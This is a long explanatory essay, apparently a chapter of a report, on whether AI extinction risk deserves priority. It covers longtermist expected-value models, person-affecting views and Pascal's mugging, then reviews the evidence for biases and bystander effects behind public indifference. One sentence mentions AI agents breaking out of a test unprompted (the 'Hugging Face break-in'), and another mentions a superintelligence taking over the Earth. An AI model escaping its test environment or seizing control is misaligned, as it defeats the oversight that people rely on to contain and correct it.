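In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. He thought the second would be many times worse, although it kills only another 1% of humanity, because it also prevents all the lives that might have followed. Humanity could survive for millions of years, so future people could vastly outnumber the 8 billion alive today.

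Longtermism is the view that improving the far future should be among our highest priorities. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill define a strong version, on which the best options in today's most important decisions are also the best, or nearly the best, for the far future, and do most of their good there. Respondents to the 2024 survey were split on whether long-run effects matter most. Those who thought so tended to rate AI risks higher and global health lower. But the risk AI poses to people alive today can also justify large spending to reduce it.

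Many longtermists also think that existential risk is high, and it seems obvious that a higher risk makes reducing it more valuable. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, shows that this does not follow. Suppose that each century of human life is worth *v*, that the chance of extinction is *r* in every century, and that a century counts only if humanity survives it. Humanity has a chance of 1 − *r* of surviving this century, (1 − *r*)² of surviving this one and the next, and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

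*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

Now suppose that a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, without affecting later centuries. Humanity has to survive this century to reach any later one, so every term in the sum contains this century's chance of survival exactly once. The project changes that factor from 1 − *r* to 1 − (1 − *f*)*r*, which makes the total *v*[1 − (1 − *f*)*r*]/*r*. The project's value is the difference between the two totals:

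*v*[1 − (1 − *f*)*r*]/*r* − *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* = *vfr*/*r* = *fv*

The project is worth the same at any level of risk, because *r* cancels out. When risk is high, the project prevents more of it, but the survivors can expect a shorter future. Halving a 20% risk adds 10 percentage points to the chance of surviving this century, and survival brings five centuries on average, including this one, so the project is worth half a century of human life. Halving a 2% risk adds only 1 point, but survival brings 50 centuries on average, so the project is again worth half a century.

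If the project instead lowers the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less when the risk is high. Cutting the risk by one point is worth half a century when the risk is 2%, but only a twentieth of a century when it is 20%.

In this model, even a project that removed all of this century's risk would add only *v*. That limit counts against the claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically more valuable than anything else, but the case for reducing it could still be very strong. With 8 billion people alive at any time, a century contains 800 billion years of human life. A project that cut the risk by a ten-thousandth of its present level would add an expected 80 million years of life. If it cost $1 billion, that would be $12.50 per year of life, which few health programmes could match. Thorstad's own example is a project that cuts the risk by one trillionth. It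 would add less than ten months of one person's life, so lifting several people out of poverty might well do more good.

If the risk is high, reducing it is not astronomically valuable even if the value of each century grows over time. Suppose that value grew with the square of the number of centuries from now. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth would then be worth only 4.5*v*, while the same proportional cut to a 0.2% risk would be worth almost 50,000*v*. The possibility of a vast future is therefore the strongest reason to work on existential risk for people who think that humanity is fairly safe.

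### If the danger passes

The result changes completely if risk is high now but will soon fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan called such a dangerous stage the "time of perils". In the simplest case, the danger lasts only for this century and every later century has a much lower risk, *s*. Survival is then worth *v*/*s* instead of *v*/*r*. The project still raises the chance of survival by *fr*, so it is worth

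*fr* × *v*/*s* = *fv* × *r*/*s*

If *r* is 20% and *s* is 0.1%, a project that cuts this century's risk by a tenth is worth 20*v*, compared with 0.1*v* if the risk never falls. Here, a higher risk today makes the project more valuable, as most people would expect.

If the danger lasts for *N* centuries, humanity also has to survive the rest of them before it reaches safety. In that case, *High risk, low reward* gives the value as

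*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *v*(1 − *s*)/*s*

The part before the plus sign is the good done during the dangerous centuries, which is always less than *fv*. The part after it is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of a safe future. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth if the risk is 20% in each dangerous century.

| Risk in each later century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
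|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 26.9*v* | 0.1*v* |

Thorstad doubts that the dangerous period will be short. Technology has made the present dangerous, and future technology may be even more powerful. Some writers hope that humanity will grow wiser, but they rarely explain how that would reduce risk so much and so quickly. Others hope that richer societies will choose to buy more safety. Thorstad replies that countries tend to underpay for protection that benefits everyone, and that new safety technology can create new risks. Settling other planets would help against asteroids, but a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth could probably deal with a colony on Mars.

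Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI will end the dangerous period, which matters most to people who worry about AI. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that if humanity survives the arrival of superintelligence, that risk may not return. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, threaten us for as long as they exist. An AI with good goals might also protect people from other dangers.

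The reply also shows how much the estimated chance of long-term survival depends on assuming a constant risk. The Stern Review, a British report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. If that rate never changed, humanity would have less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting another 10,000 years. The reply rejects this as far too pessimistic and puts the chance that something will secure our long-term survival at 5% or 10%.

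Thorstad's conclusion holds only if we are almost sure that humanity will never become safe. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the risk stays at 20% per century for two centuries and then falls to 0.01%, and a 95% chance that it stays at 20% forever. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 8*v* on average, roughly 80 times as much as if the high risk were certain to continue.

In *Charting the precipice*, Bernard (2023) lists 18 premises that a strong version of the hopeful story might need. Some come from Carlsmith's argument that AI is dangerous. Others are that well-aligned AI will solve the remaining existential risks, keep them solved and lead to a very large future that is good overall. AI might instead make us richer but no safer, or help to create new weapons faster than defences. Bernard considers it reasonable to give the whole story a low probability, perhaps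 below 1%, though some of the premises may not be necessary.

### Lives that never begin

Some people reject the whole calculation because they do not think that failing to create future people is a loss. Philosophers call this a person-affecting view. On the simplest version, we need to consider only the people who already exist or who will exist whatever we choose. Someone who never exists misses nothing, so on this view a future without people harms nobody.

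On this view, Parfit's two wars are almost equally bad. The first kills about 7.9 billion people and the second kills about 80 million more. Both are terrible, because the victims lose the rest of their lives and everything they hoped to do. Someone who holds this view and puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% still counts 400 million expected deaths. They can't claim that the risk outweighs every other problem by a factor of trillions, but they can compare it with malaria or pandemics by expected deaths. Their choice between causes will then probably depend on how much the same effort would achieve on each.

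The simplest version leads to conclusions few people accept. It gives no reason to avoid having a child whose life would contain nothing but pain, since that child would not otherwise exist. Large policies also affect who is born, because they change when people meet and have children. If we burned all the world's coal, most people alive in 2300 would owe their existence to that choice, and on this view we would not have wronged them, however bad their lives were. Defenders have developed more complicated versions to avoid these results, and the disagreement continues.

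Other people think future lives matter but doubt that they will be good. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* points out that human survival could be bad if people will cause more suffering than happiness, including among animals. But human extinction could also make things worse, since wild animals would go on suffering and perhaps only humans could ever help them. Someone with these doubts may prefer to work against factory farming, because doing so would reduce suffering now and might make a long future better.

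### Tiny chances of vast payoffs

Suppose a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic tomorrow to save a quadrillion lives in return. You think the promise has a one in a trillion chance of being true. The expected gain is still 1,000 lives, so maximising expected value would mean handing over the wallet. If you think the chance is smaller, the stranger can promise more lives. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", and they call a decision rule fanatical if it always prefers a tiny chance of a large enough payoff to a certain, modest good.

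Arguments from the size of the future can come close to betting on a tiny chance of a huge payoff. Bernard quotes a claim that even the tiniest cut in existential risk might be worth more than saving a billion lives for certain. If the hopeful story about the future has a probability well below 1%, anyone who relies on it alone is making such a bet. People who dislike these bets can give small probabilities less weight than expected value does, or ignore them below some threshold. But they may then also have to ignore small risks that clearly matter when many people face them. In the 2024 survey, respondents who were comfortable with low-probability, high-impact projects tended to rate AI risks higher and global health lower.

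One of Trötzmüller's interviewees described existential risk from AI as a case of Pascal's mugging because they thought there was too little evidence for it. Like the comparison with Pascal's wager, this objection doesn't apply to someone who accepts a risk of several per cent. Most people would refuse to board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing, and few would consider that fanatical.

One person may have little chance of reducing even a large risk. 80,000 Hours very roughly estimates that one more worker might reduce existential risk by between one in 100,000, on an exceptionally promising problem, and one in a billion, on a much less promising one. Even at the top of that range, a worker would almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives.

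Voters face similar odds, and few people think it fanatical to vote. If 1,000 people each lowered the risk by one in 100,000, together they would lower it by a full percentage point. By contrast, if 1,000 strangers promised magic, almost certainly all of them would still be lying. If each of the 1,000 people lowered the risk by only one in a billion, together they would lower it by one in a million, and each would save an expected eight lives, counting only people alive today. Someone who expects to have so little effect on AI could accept the full danger and still reasonably become a doctor, or give to a health charity that can save more than eight lives with near certainty.

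## Do psychological biases explain the disregard?

Some people have compared AI with malaria and chosen to prioritise malaria, but most have never made the comparison. Some writers think ordinary flaws in human judgement are what stop them. The danger is vast and unprecedented, it may grow faster than people expect, and it involves their own death. Psychologists have described biases that affect how people think about each of these features.

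Yudkowsky (2006) made the first detailed case in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, a draft chapter of the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Nobody had yet run experiments on the psychology of existential risk, so he relied on studies of people's judgments about birds, floods and drinking water. Psychologists have since repeated many of their field's classic experiments with larger samples, and some findings have replicated much better than others.

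### Large numbers of victims

In one of these studies, researchers told three groups that migrating birds were drowning in uncovered oil ponds, and asked how much extra tax they would pay for nets. People who read that 2,000 birds died each year offered $80 on average. Those who read 20,000 offered $78, and those who read 200,000 offered $88. Psychologists call this insensitivity to numbers scope neglect. The usual explanation is that people picture a single exhausted bird with oily feathers, and decide how much to offer largely by how that picture makes them feel. If scope neglect also applies to human deaths, eight billion may feel little worse than a million.

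Offers need not rise in exact proportion, since few households could pay $8,000 for birds, but an extra $8 for another 198,000 birds is hard to defend. People do respond when the numbers differ enough. In a study of drinking water that Yudkowsky cites, people would pay about four times as much when the death rate was 600 times higher.

Later work suggests people notice numbers more than the bird study implies. Data Colada, a blog that checks published research, twice reran an experiment in which people had offered about $15 to help one child and $18 to help twenty. Both times, people offered significantly more for twenty. *The elusive power of the individual victim* tested the related claim that people give more to one victim than to many, and found no difference between the two kinds of charity appeal.

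Another finding has replicated less well. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, reported that people valued saving a fixed number of lives less when more lives were at risk. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, tried to replicate two of the original studies. According to FORRT's replication database entry, *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, all three of their attempts to replicate the first study showed the opposite effect, and the overall outcome was mixed.

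Still, *Investigating (sequential) unit asking* treats it as established that donations respond only weakly to the scale of a problem, and describes an unsuccessful attempt to correct this by leading donors through a series of questions. People seem to value saving more lives more highly, but far less than in proportion to the number of lives.

### Is extinction uniquely bad?

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, ran some of the first experiments on how people judge human extinction. Adapting Parfit's comparison of two wars, they asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or between the last two. Those who chose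 the last two thought extinction uniquely bad, since losing the final 20% of humanity mattered more to them than losing the first 80%.

The researchers randomly assigned 1,251 Britons and 855 Americans to five versions of the question. The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras, not people | 44% | 35% |
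| It makes people sterile instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Humanity, if it survives, will enjoy a very long and far better future | 77% | 67% |

Oxford students gave similar answers. In the basic version, 37% found extinction uniquely bad, compared with 77% in the version with the better future. But among people who called reducing existential risk their most important cause, 86% found extinction uniquely bad even in the basic version.

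Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and overlook the long term. The zebra and sterility versions support the first point, because fewer people die in them, though the American result for sterility narrowly missed statistical significance. The reminder supports the second point, but it told participants that extinction would leave "no future for humanity", so some may have guessed which answer the researchers wanted. The percentages leave out people who ranked the outcomes in another order. If everyone is counted, the British share still rises from 19% to 39% with the reminder.

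The basic answer is not necessarily a mistake. On a person-affecting view, the first difference is greater because it involves four times as many deaths. The experiments therefore help explain why few people give extinction the extraordinary priority that longtermists do, but they don't explain why anyone would ignore it.

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people about extinction from any cause, with AI as one example. The median American put the chance this century at 5%, but thought it would have to reach 30% before preventing extinction became society's top priority. In China the figures were 15% and 40%.

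Many of these answers are inconsistent. Of the 185 people in the first American sample, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be "the very highest priority", yet 71% set a threshold above their own estimate of the risk, so at least 34% did both.

The researchers then tried to correct two suspected errors. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million, to help them see how much larger extinction is. Their median threshold for making extinction prevention the top priority was a 9.5% risk, compared with 20% for the others. But when participants had to divide limited resources between preventing extinction and problems such as healthcare and education, both groups gave extinction about the same priority. In another experiment, half of the 568 participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to use expected value. The lesson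 didn't change their priorities either, and their median estimate of the risk was 5%, compared with 12% among those who had no lesson.

Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed, but their own data give some reason to doubt this. The groups that received no lesson in the two experiments differed by 1.2 points on the same seven-point scale, with one leaning towards prioritising extinction risk and the other towards present problems. Something about the samples or the order of the questions apparently mattered far more than either lesson, which suggests that many people make up their ranking as they answer.

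### Remembered disasters

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, which is called the availability heuristic. In a 1978 study of causes of death, participants thought that accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease killed about 16 times as many. They also thought that homicide killed more people than diabetes. A follow-up study found that such errors correlated closely with how often two newspapers reported each kind of death (0.85 and 0.89).

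Later studies have found the same general pattern, but memory may not explain all of it. Anyone who guesses cautiously will overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones. The newspaper result is also only a correlation, and editors and readers may both be drawn to violent deaths.

Yudkowsky thinks this habit makes people underestimate the risk of human extinction, because nobody can remember one. He compares them to people on flood plains, who tend to treat the worst flood they have experienced as the worst that could happen. Dams can make people less careful by preventing the small floods that would have kept them alert.

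The median American gives extinction a 5% probability, almost the same as the 6% that Coleman and colleagues report from a survey of 80 specialists in extinction risk. If people disregarded the risk because biases made them underestimate it, the public's figure should be very low. Availability, the tendency to judge by what comes easily to mind, better explains why the risk isn't prominent in people's thinking. People asked to name the country's biggest problem can easily recall a high grocery bill, but not an AI catastrophe.

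### Exponential growth and optimism

Something that doubles every year becomes 1,024 times as large in ten years. A person who sees it double once and expects the same absolute gain each year will predict that it becomes only 11 times as large. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, who want to mobilise the public behind AI regulation, cite experiments from 1975 onwards in which people made this kind of error. A 2021 study found such errors even among highly educated people who knew about the bias. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that this bias makes forecasts such as *AI 2027* feel unrealistic to most readers.

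The bias is well documented, but it leads people to underestimate AI only if AI is improving exponentially and will keep doing so. It also affects judgments of how fast AI will improve, not how dangerous it will be. Between 2022 and 2023, AI researchers came to expect advanced AI sooner, but their median estimate of the risk did not change.

People also often seem optimistic about their own futures. In 1980 the psychologist Neil Weinstein found that students, on average, thought themselves less likely than their classmates to suffer misfortunes such as divorce or a heart attack. Researchers have found the same pattern many times since, but some of the apparent optimism may be accurate. If one person in ten carries a gene that gives them a 50% chance of an illness, and everyone else has a 1% chance, the average risk is 5.9%. The 90% without the gene would then be right to call their own risk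 below average.

Optimism about faring better than other people is a poor explanation of disregard for extinction, because extinction would kill everyone. In an American survey by Schubert and colleagues, the more optimistic people were, the worse they thought extinction would be, presumably because they expected more from the future.

Optimism about plans is more relevant. Yudkowsky describes students who took 55 days on average to finish a thesis, 22 days longer than they had predicted and a week longer than their own worst-case estimate. AI developers could similarly underestimate how long alignment will take. But they may also underestimate how long it will take to build superhuman AI, which would leave more time to prepare.

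### Thoughts of death

Terror management theory holds that people protect themselves from the fear of death by clinging to the values of their culture. In a 1994 experiment, thinking about their own death strengthened Americans' preference for the writer of a pro-American essay over the writer of an anti-American one. Trippenbach and colleagues apply the theory to AI, arguing that a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" sets off these defences and leads people to dismiss it.

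*Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019) reports an attempt to repeat the 1994 result with more than 2,200 people in 21 American laboratories. About half of the laboratories followed a procedure that the organisers had developed with several of the original researchers, and the others designed their own from the published article. Neither group of laboratories found the effect. *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science* (Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues) gives the overall difference as 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17. With a difference of that size, a random person from the group that thought about death would have a stronger pro-American preference than a random person from the comparison group about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

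Defenders of the theory replied that the original plan required at least 40 people per condition in each laboratory. When they left out the smaller laboratories, they found a significant effect. Hoogeveen and colleagues then analysed the data using 45 rules for whom to include, and most of the analyses gave evidence against an effect. At least one of the original researchers had also objected to the timing, around the 2016 presidential election. Klein and colleagues accept that the effect could still occur under other conditions.

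Treger, Benau and Timko (2023) also report a set of failed replications in *Not so terrifying after all?*, and *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* describes two more, with 101 Norwegians and 784 Americans. In *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?*, Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) combined 64 results on whether reminders of death strengthen the influence of social norms. The average effect was 0.34 standard deviations, but correcting for unpublished failures and flexible analysis reduced it to between −0.36 and 0.15.

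A narrower claim has held up, that writing about death brings more death-related words to mind. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested this by having people in 11 countries write about either their own death or dental pain. Some then completed fragments such as COFF_ _, which could become "coffin" or "coffee". The result doesn't show that a warning about AI makes people reject the argument behind it. People may well avoid thinking about death, but terror management experiments are weak evidence that this explains disregard for AI risk.

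### Not wanting to know

The mathematician Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, describes a different kind of avoidance. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he writes that part of him had been "actively resisting" thinking about the subject because he feared the moral responsibilities it might bring. He wondered whether, if he came to believe that AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone within five years, he could look his one-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to prevent it.

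Gowers had done the same thing before. Someone once told him that nobody could read Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* without becoming a vegetarian, so he never read it and went on eating meat. He put off *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for similar reasons. After he agreed to advise Jacob Tsimerman's new institute for AI safety, he decided he ought to study the question. When another mathematician gave him the book, he finished it within 24 hours.

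He now regards his earlier objections as "layer-1" arguments, which occur to people first and already have standard replies. His main objection, in a recorded conversation with Yudkowsky in January 2025, was that AI would have to be able to want things before it could want to kill us. Reading more did not lead him to adopt a particular view, and he remains very uncertain about the risk.

Gowers's candid account is a single case, so it doesn't show how common this is, but it does show that people can avoid a subject without being afraid of death or bad at arithmetic. It also suggests that avoidance affects what people read before it affects what they conclude. Gowers also had an ordinary reason for neglecting AI, since he had long worried more about climate change.

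For people who build AI, believing in the danger may mean thinking worse of their own work. *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, a guide from PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development, quotes Yoshua Bengio on why he took so long to worry. He said it was "very hard, in terms of your ego", to accept that decades of work might be dangerous, and that he probably hadn't wanted to think about it much.

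Salaries and shares also give some people a financial reason to disregard the risk. Self-interest can change how much proof people demand without making them lie. Yudkowsky cites the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, who observed that people ask whether the evidence *allows* them to believe a welcome conclusion, but whether it *compels* them to believe an unwelcome one. Knowledge may make this bias worse. In experiments on gun control and affirmative action, politically knowledgeable students were more biased, apparently because they could think of more objections to arguments they disliked.

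If income were the main cause of disbelief, AI researchers in industry should be much less worried than those in universities, but AI Impacts found no such gap. This does not rule out self-interest, since professors also owe their status to AI and many hope for jobs in industry. A better test would be to track the same people's views as they join and leave AI companies, starting well before each move. Otherwise, when people left because they were worried, leaving would seem to have caused the worry.

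### Biases towards alarm

The same flaws can make people worry too much. Adding details to a story makes it less probable, but often makes it more convincing. Yudkowsky describes a study in which business students about to travel to Thailand would pay an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, but only $7.44 for the entire trip. A scenario such as *AI 2027*, with its dates, factories and biological weapons, may gain credibility in the same way.

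People also tend to overestimate the chance that every event in a series will happen. Seven independent events that each have a 90% chance will all occur only 48% of the time. Someone making this mistake would find Carlsmith's chain of premises too persuasive. But people underestimate the chance that at least one of many unlikely events will happen, so they could be too calm about extinction if it has many possible causes.

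Films supply vivid examples of AI catastrophe, which has never happened. Yudkowsky complained that journalists recalled the *Terminator* films almost as if they were historical cases. People's general feelings about AI also affect how they judge its risks. In experiments on technologies such as nuclear power, people who learned that the benefits were smaller judged the risks to be greater, though they had learned nothing new about the risks. An office worker who resents a chatbot may find extinction from AI more plausible for the same reason.

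People who worry about AI have their own incentives. Safety researchers often depend on donors who fear AI, and someone who has given up a career for the cause would find it painful to conclude that the danger was imaginary. Yudkowsky, who has spent most of his career on the problem, admits in the same chapter that he once gave a 90% chance that people would develop AI between 2005 and 2025, most likely around 2018. By 2006 he called that estimate "complete gibberish".

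### Telling bias from reasonable doubt

A belief can have a bad cause and still be true. If a man thinks AI is harmless because he owns shares in Nvidia, his owning them is not evidence for or against that belief. Yudkowsky warned his readers against judging a belief by its psychological cause: "If there are no factual errors, then what matters the psychology?"

PauseAI takes the danger for granted when it explains why people call the warnings hype or the worried a cult. It says people prefer these explanations because they are comforting. A skeptic could just as easily say that believers enjoy feeling chosen to save the world. Neither claim is evidence about whether developers can control a superintelligence.

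Knowing why someone holds a belief helps us decide how much to rely on them. If an executive would call the risk negligible whether it was large or small, we should ignore the statement rather than treat it as a sign of danger.

To test whether people are less likely to believe something that would require a sacrifice, an experimenter could give everyone the same argument about AI, then tell a randomly chosen half that anyone who accepts it ought to donate a tenth of their income. The donation has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, so reasonable doubters should give the same probability of danger in both groups. If people who were told about the donation gave a lower probability, they would be doing what Gowers feared he was doing. If further work were less valuable, that would be a good reason to donate less, but not to change the probability.

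Another experiment could test for double standards. Skeptics and worried people would judge the same flawed study of AI behaviour, but half of each group would read that the results were alarming and half that they were reassuring. Biased readers on either side would find more flaws in the version they disliked. The experimenters would have to allow for surprising results reasonably deserving more scrutiny.

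People can also test themselves by writing down in advance what would change their minds. A skeptic who said in 2025 that they would worry if AI agents broke out of a test without being told to should have become more worried after the Hugging Face break-in. Someone who expects disaster by 2030 should say now how much they will lower their estimate of the risk if it hasn't happened by then.

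## How can the apparent indifference of others keep people silent?

People judge danger partly by how others react to it. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley gave students a questionnaire, then let smoke into the room. Yudkowsky reports the results of three versions of the experiment in his essay *Bystander Apathy*.

| Who was in the room | Who reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 75% of students |
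| Three students who knew nothing about the experiment | Somebody in 38% of groups |
| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 10% of students |

If each of three students had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, at least one would have reported it about 98% of the time. In the third version, the actors stared briefly at the smoke, shrugged and went back to their forms, according to Weird Universe's *The Smoke-Filled Room*. Nine of the ten students who sat with them stayed for the full six minutes while the room filled with smoke.

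The experiment had only eight groups of three, and ten students with actors, so the exact percentages mean little. The general finding is more secure, because *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) cites many studies in which the presence of others made a person less likely to help.

The effect also depends on how obvious the danger is. The British Psychological Society describes a 2005 experiment in which participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50% of participants who were alone went to help her, compared with 6% of those with company. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%.

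### "No fire alarm"

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) applies the smoke experiment to AI. A student who sees smoke does not want to panic over nothing, so he tries to look calm while he checks how the others are reacting. The others do the same, so everyone sees a room full of calm people. Visible smoke is a surer sign of fire than a ringing alarm, yet people leave when they hear the alarm because they know everyone else has heard it too and nobody will laugh at them. Yudkowsky infers that fear of looking foolish held the students back more than doubt about the fire did.

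He predicted that AI would never set off such an alarm, because people could always explain a warning sign away. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, people mostly concluded that chess was easier for machines than they had thought. Experts might not see the danger coming either. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, and two years later he helped build the first aeroplane. On this view, anyone who waits until everybody agrees it is time to act will start too late.

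The analogy is weak in several ways. One reader of the essay pointed out that schools drill children to obey fire alarms, so people may leave out of habit and not because the alarm makes leaving socially acceptable. The students all knew what smoke could mean, whereas someone who is calm about AI may have studied the evidence and concluded that there is no danger. A student could also deal with the smoke by going into the hallway and telling someone, but telling someone would not solve the problem of superintelligence. The students had only six minutes to react, while people have argued about AI in public for decades.

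Yudkowsky's prediction has held up only in part. He wrote that people would never, "before the end", be able to treat AGI's imminent arrival as common knowledge and act on it without fear of looking stupid. By autumn 2026 the heads of leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and most Americans told pollsters they were concerned about human survival. Raising the subject now takes much less courage than it did in 2017. But Trump's "hoax" remark and Pinker's essays that same autumn showed that people still disagree about whether the danger is real.

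### Evidence, embarrassment and futility

Other people's calm can keep someone quiet in at least three ways. First, it may persuade them that there is no danger. Taking calm as evidence of safety is often sensible, as when a passenger on a shaking aeroplane sees that the flight attendant is unconcerned. But it is unreliable when the calm people are also judging the danger only by one another's reactions.

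Someone may instead remain worried but be afraid to say so. A junior researcher who talks about extinction might lose the respect of colleagues or a chance of promotion, whether or not the worry is justified.

People may also stay silent because they expect to achieve nothing unless others join in. *Threshold Models of Social Influence* (2009) lists this among the reasons people join or avoid collective action, since they judge its chances of success partly by how many others take part. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) suggests that many Americans feel this way about AI. About 30% thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, but a majority expected somebody to do it anyway. Half expected companies to build AI at the level of human experts with minimal safeguards. However, the survey did not measure what respondents thought other Americans believed, and a person could think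 the whole country agrees with them but still expect companies to ignore public opinion.

In *Bystander Apathy*, Yudkowsky describes another cause of inaction, diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone hopes that somebody else will go first and bear the burden. As more people join in, someone who is leaving the job to others becomes less willing to help, whereas someone who thought action was futile becomes more willing.

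Anonymous polls can partly separate these explanations. People persuaded by others' calm will tell a pollster they are not worried, but people who fear ridicule or think action is pointless will say they are. Since 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac they were concerned, most of the public's silence can't come from a belief that there is no danger. Much of the silence may have nothing to do with other people, though, because many of the 73% were only somewhat concerned and had more immediate problems.

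### Common knowledge

Suppose ten employees of an AI company are all worried about its next model. Each would sign a letter of protest if at least five others did, but nobody signs because each thinks the other nine are content. This is called pluralistic ignorance.

Now suppose that a pollster surveys the ten employees and privately emails each one the result, that all ten are worried. Each employee now knows that the others are worried, but may still hesitate because they don't know whether the others have seen the email. If the pollster reads out the result at a staff meeting, it becomes common knowledge, because everyone hears it and sees that everyone else has heard it. Each employee then has much better reason to expect five others to sign. A public list of names, like the one under the 2023 statement on extinction, can therefore change behaviour more than a confidential poll with the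 same result.

### A crowd of 100

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, by the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), shows how much can depend on a single person. It defines a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must act before that person will, which is the point where the benefits of joining begin to exceed the drawbacks. The main example is a riot, but the model also covers strikes, votes and leaving a dull lecture early.

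Imagine 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window without waiting for anyone. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins, the person with threshold 2 sees two, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first rioter still breaks a window, but everyone else is waiting to see at least two rioters. The riot ends with one participant, though the average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51.

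The general rule is

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)]

Here *r*(*t*) is the share of the crowd that has joined by step *t*, and *F*(*x*) is the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower. The process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*, meaning that everyone whose threshold has been met has already joined. In the second crowd, this happens when 1% of people have joined.

Granovetter imagines newspapers describing the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a "demented troublemaker". Both descriptions would be wrong, because the crowds are almost identical. An outsider who sees 99 quiet employees at an AI company could misjudge their views in the same way.

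Real people are less rigid than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let each person sometimes act too early or too late. In their version, the chance that someone acts is

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*m*(*T* − *L*)))

*T* is the person's threshold as a percentage of the group, *L* is the percentage already acting, and *m* sets how strictly people keep to their thresholds. If *m* is 0.2, a person with a threshold of 2 who sees one rioter has a 45% chance of joining at that step. Several other people have nearly as good a chance, so the missing person seldom delays the crowd for long. Macy and Evtushenko found that a little randomness made the group's outcome more predictable.

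The problem is harder to solve when nobody will start. Macy and Evtushenko describe a group in which everyone has a threshold of 1. Its members are on average far keener to act than Granovetter's crowd, but without any randomness they will all wait forever for someone else to throw the first rock. Neither work tests its model on a real crowd, so the models show what could happen but not how often it does.

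### What people guess about one another

Psychologists have measured pluralistic ignorance most thoroughly for climate change. In *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) asked 6,119 adults what percentage of Americans supported each of four major policies. They compared the guesses with polls the same survey company had conducted that year using the same policy descriptions.

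Between 66% and 80% of Americans supported each policy, but on average people guessed that only 37% to 43% did. Support for a carbon tax was 67%, and the average guess was 37%. People also thought that 43% of the country was worried about climate change, when the true figure was 66%. Democrats, Republicans and independents all guessed too low, and people were no better at judging their own state than the whole country.

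Many people choose 50% when they have no idea of the answer, which makes any large majority look smaller than it is. That can't fully explain these results, because the average guesses were well below 50% and many respondents chose a figure near 25%. Sparkman and colleagues found larger errors among conservatives, people in more conservative states and people who followed conservative news, but did not show that any of these factors caused the errors.

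Concern for future generations is closer to existential risk. In *Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations*, Law, Young and Syropoulos asked 499 Americans how far into the future people still deserve some moral concern, and asked another 499 to guess the average answer. The first group's average answer was 28 generations, or about 700 years, while the second group guessed 21. The first group also said, on average, that the government should consider 16 generations when it makes laws, while the second group guessed 13.

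Law and colleagues call this a drastic underestimate, which is too strong. The guesses varied enormously, and the seven-generation gap was only about a third of their standard deviation, compared with 1.27 standard deviations for the carbon tax. On average, participants still guessed that other Americans' concern extended 21 generations, or about five centuries, into the future.

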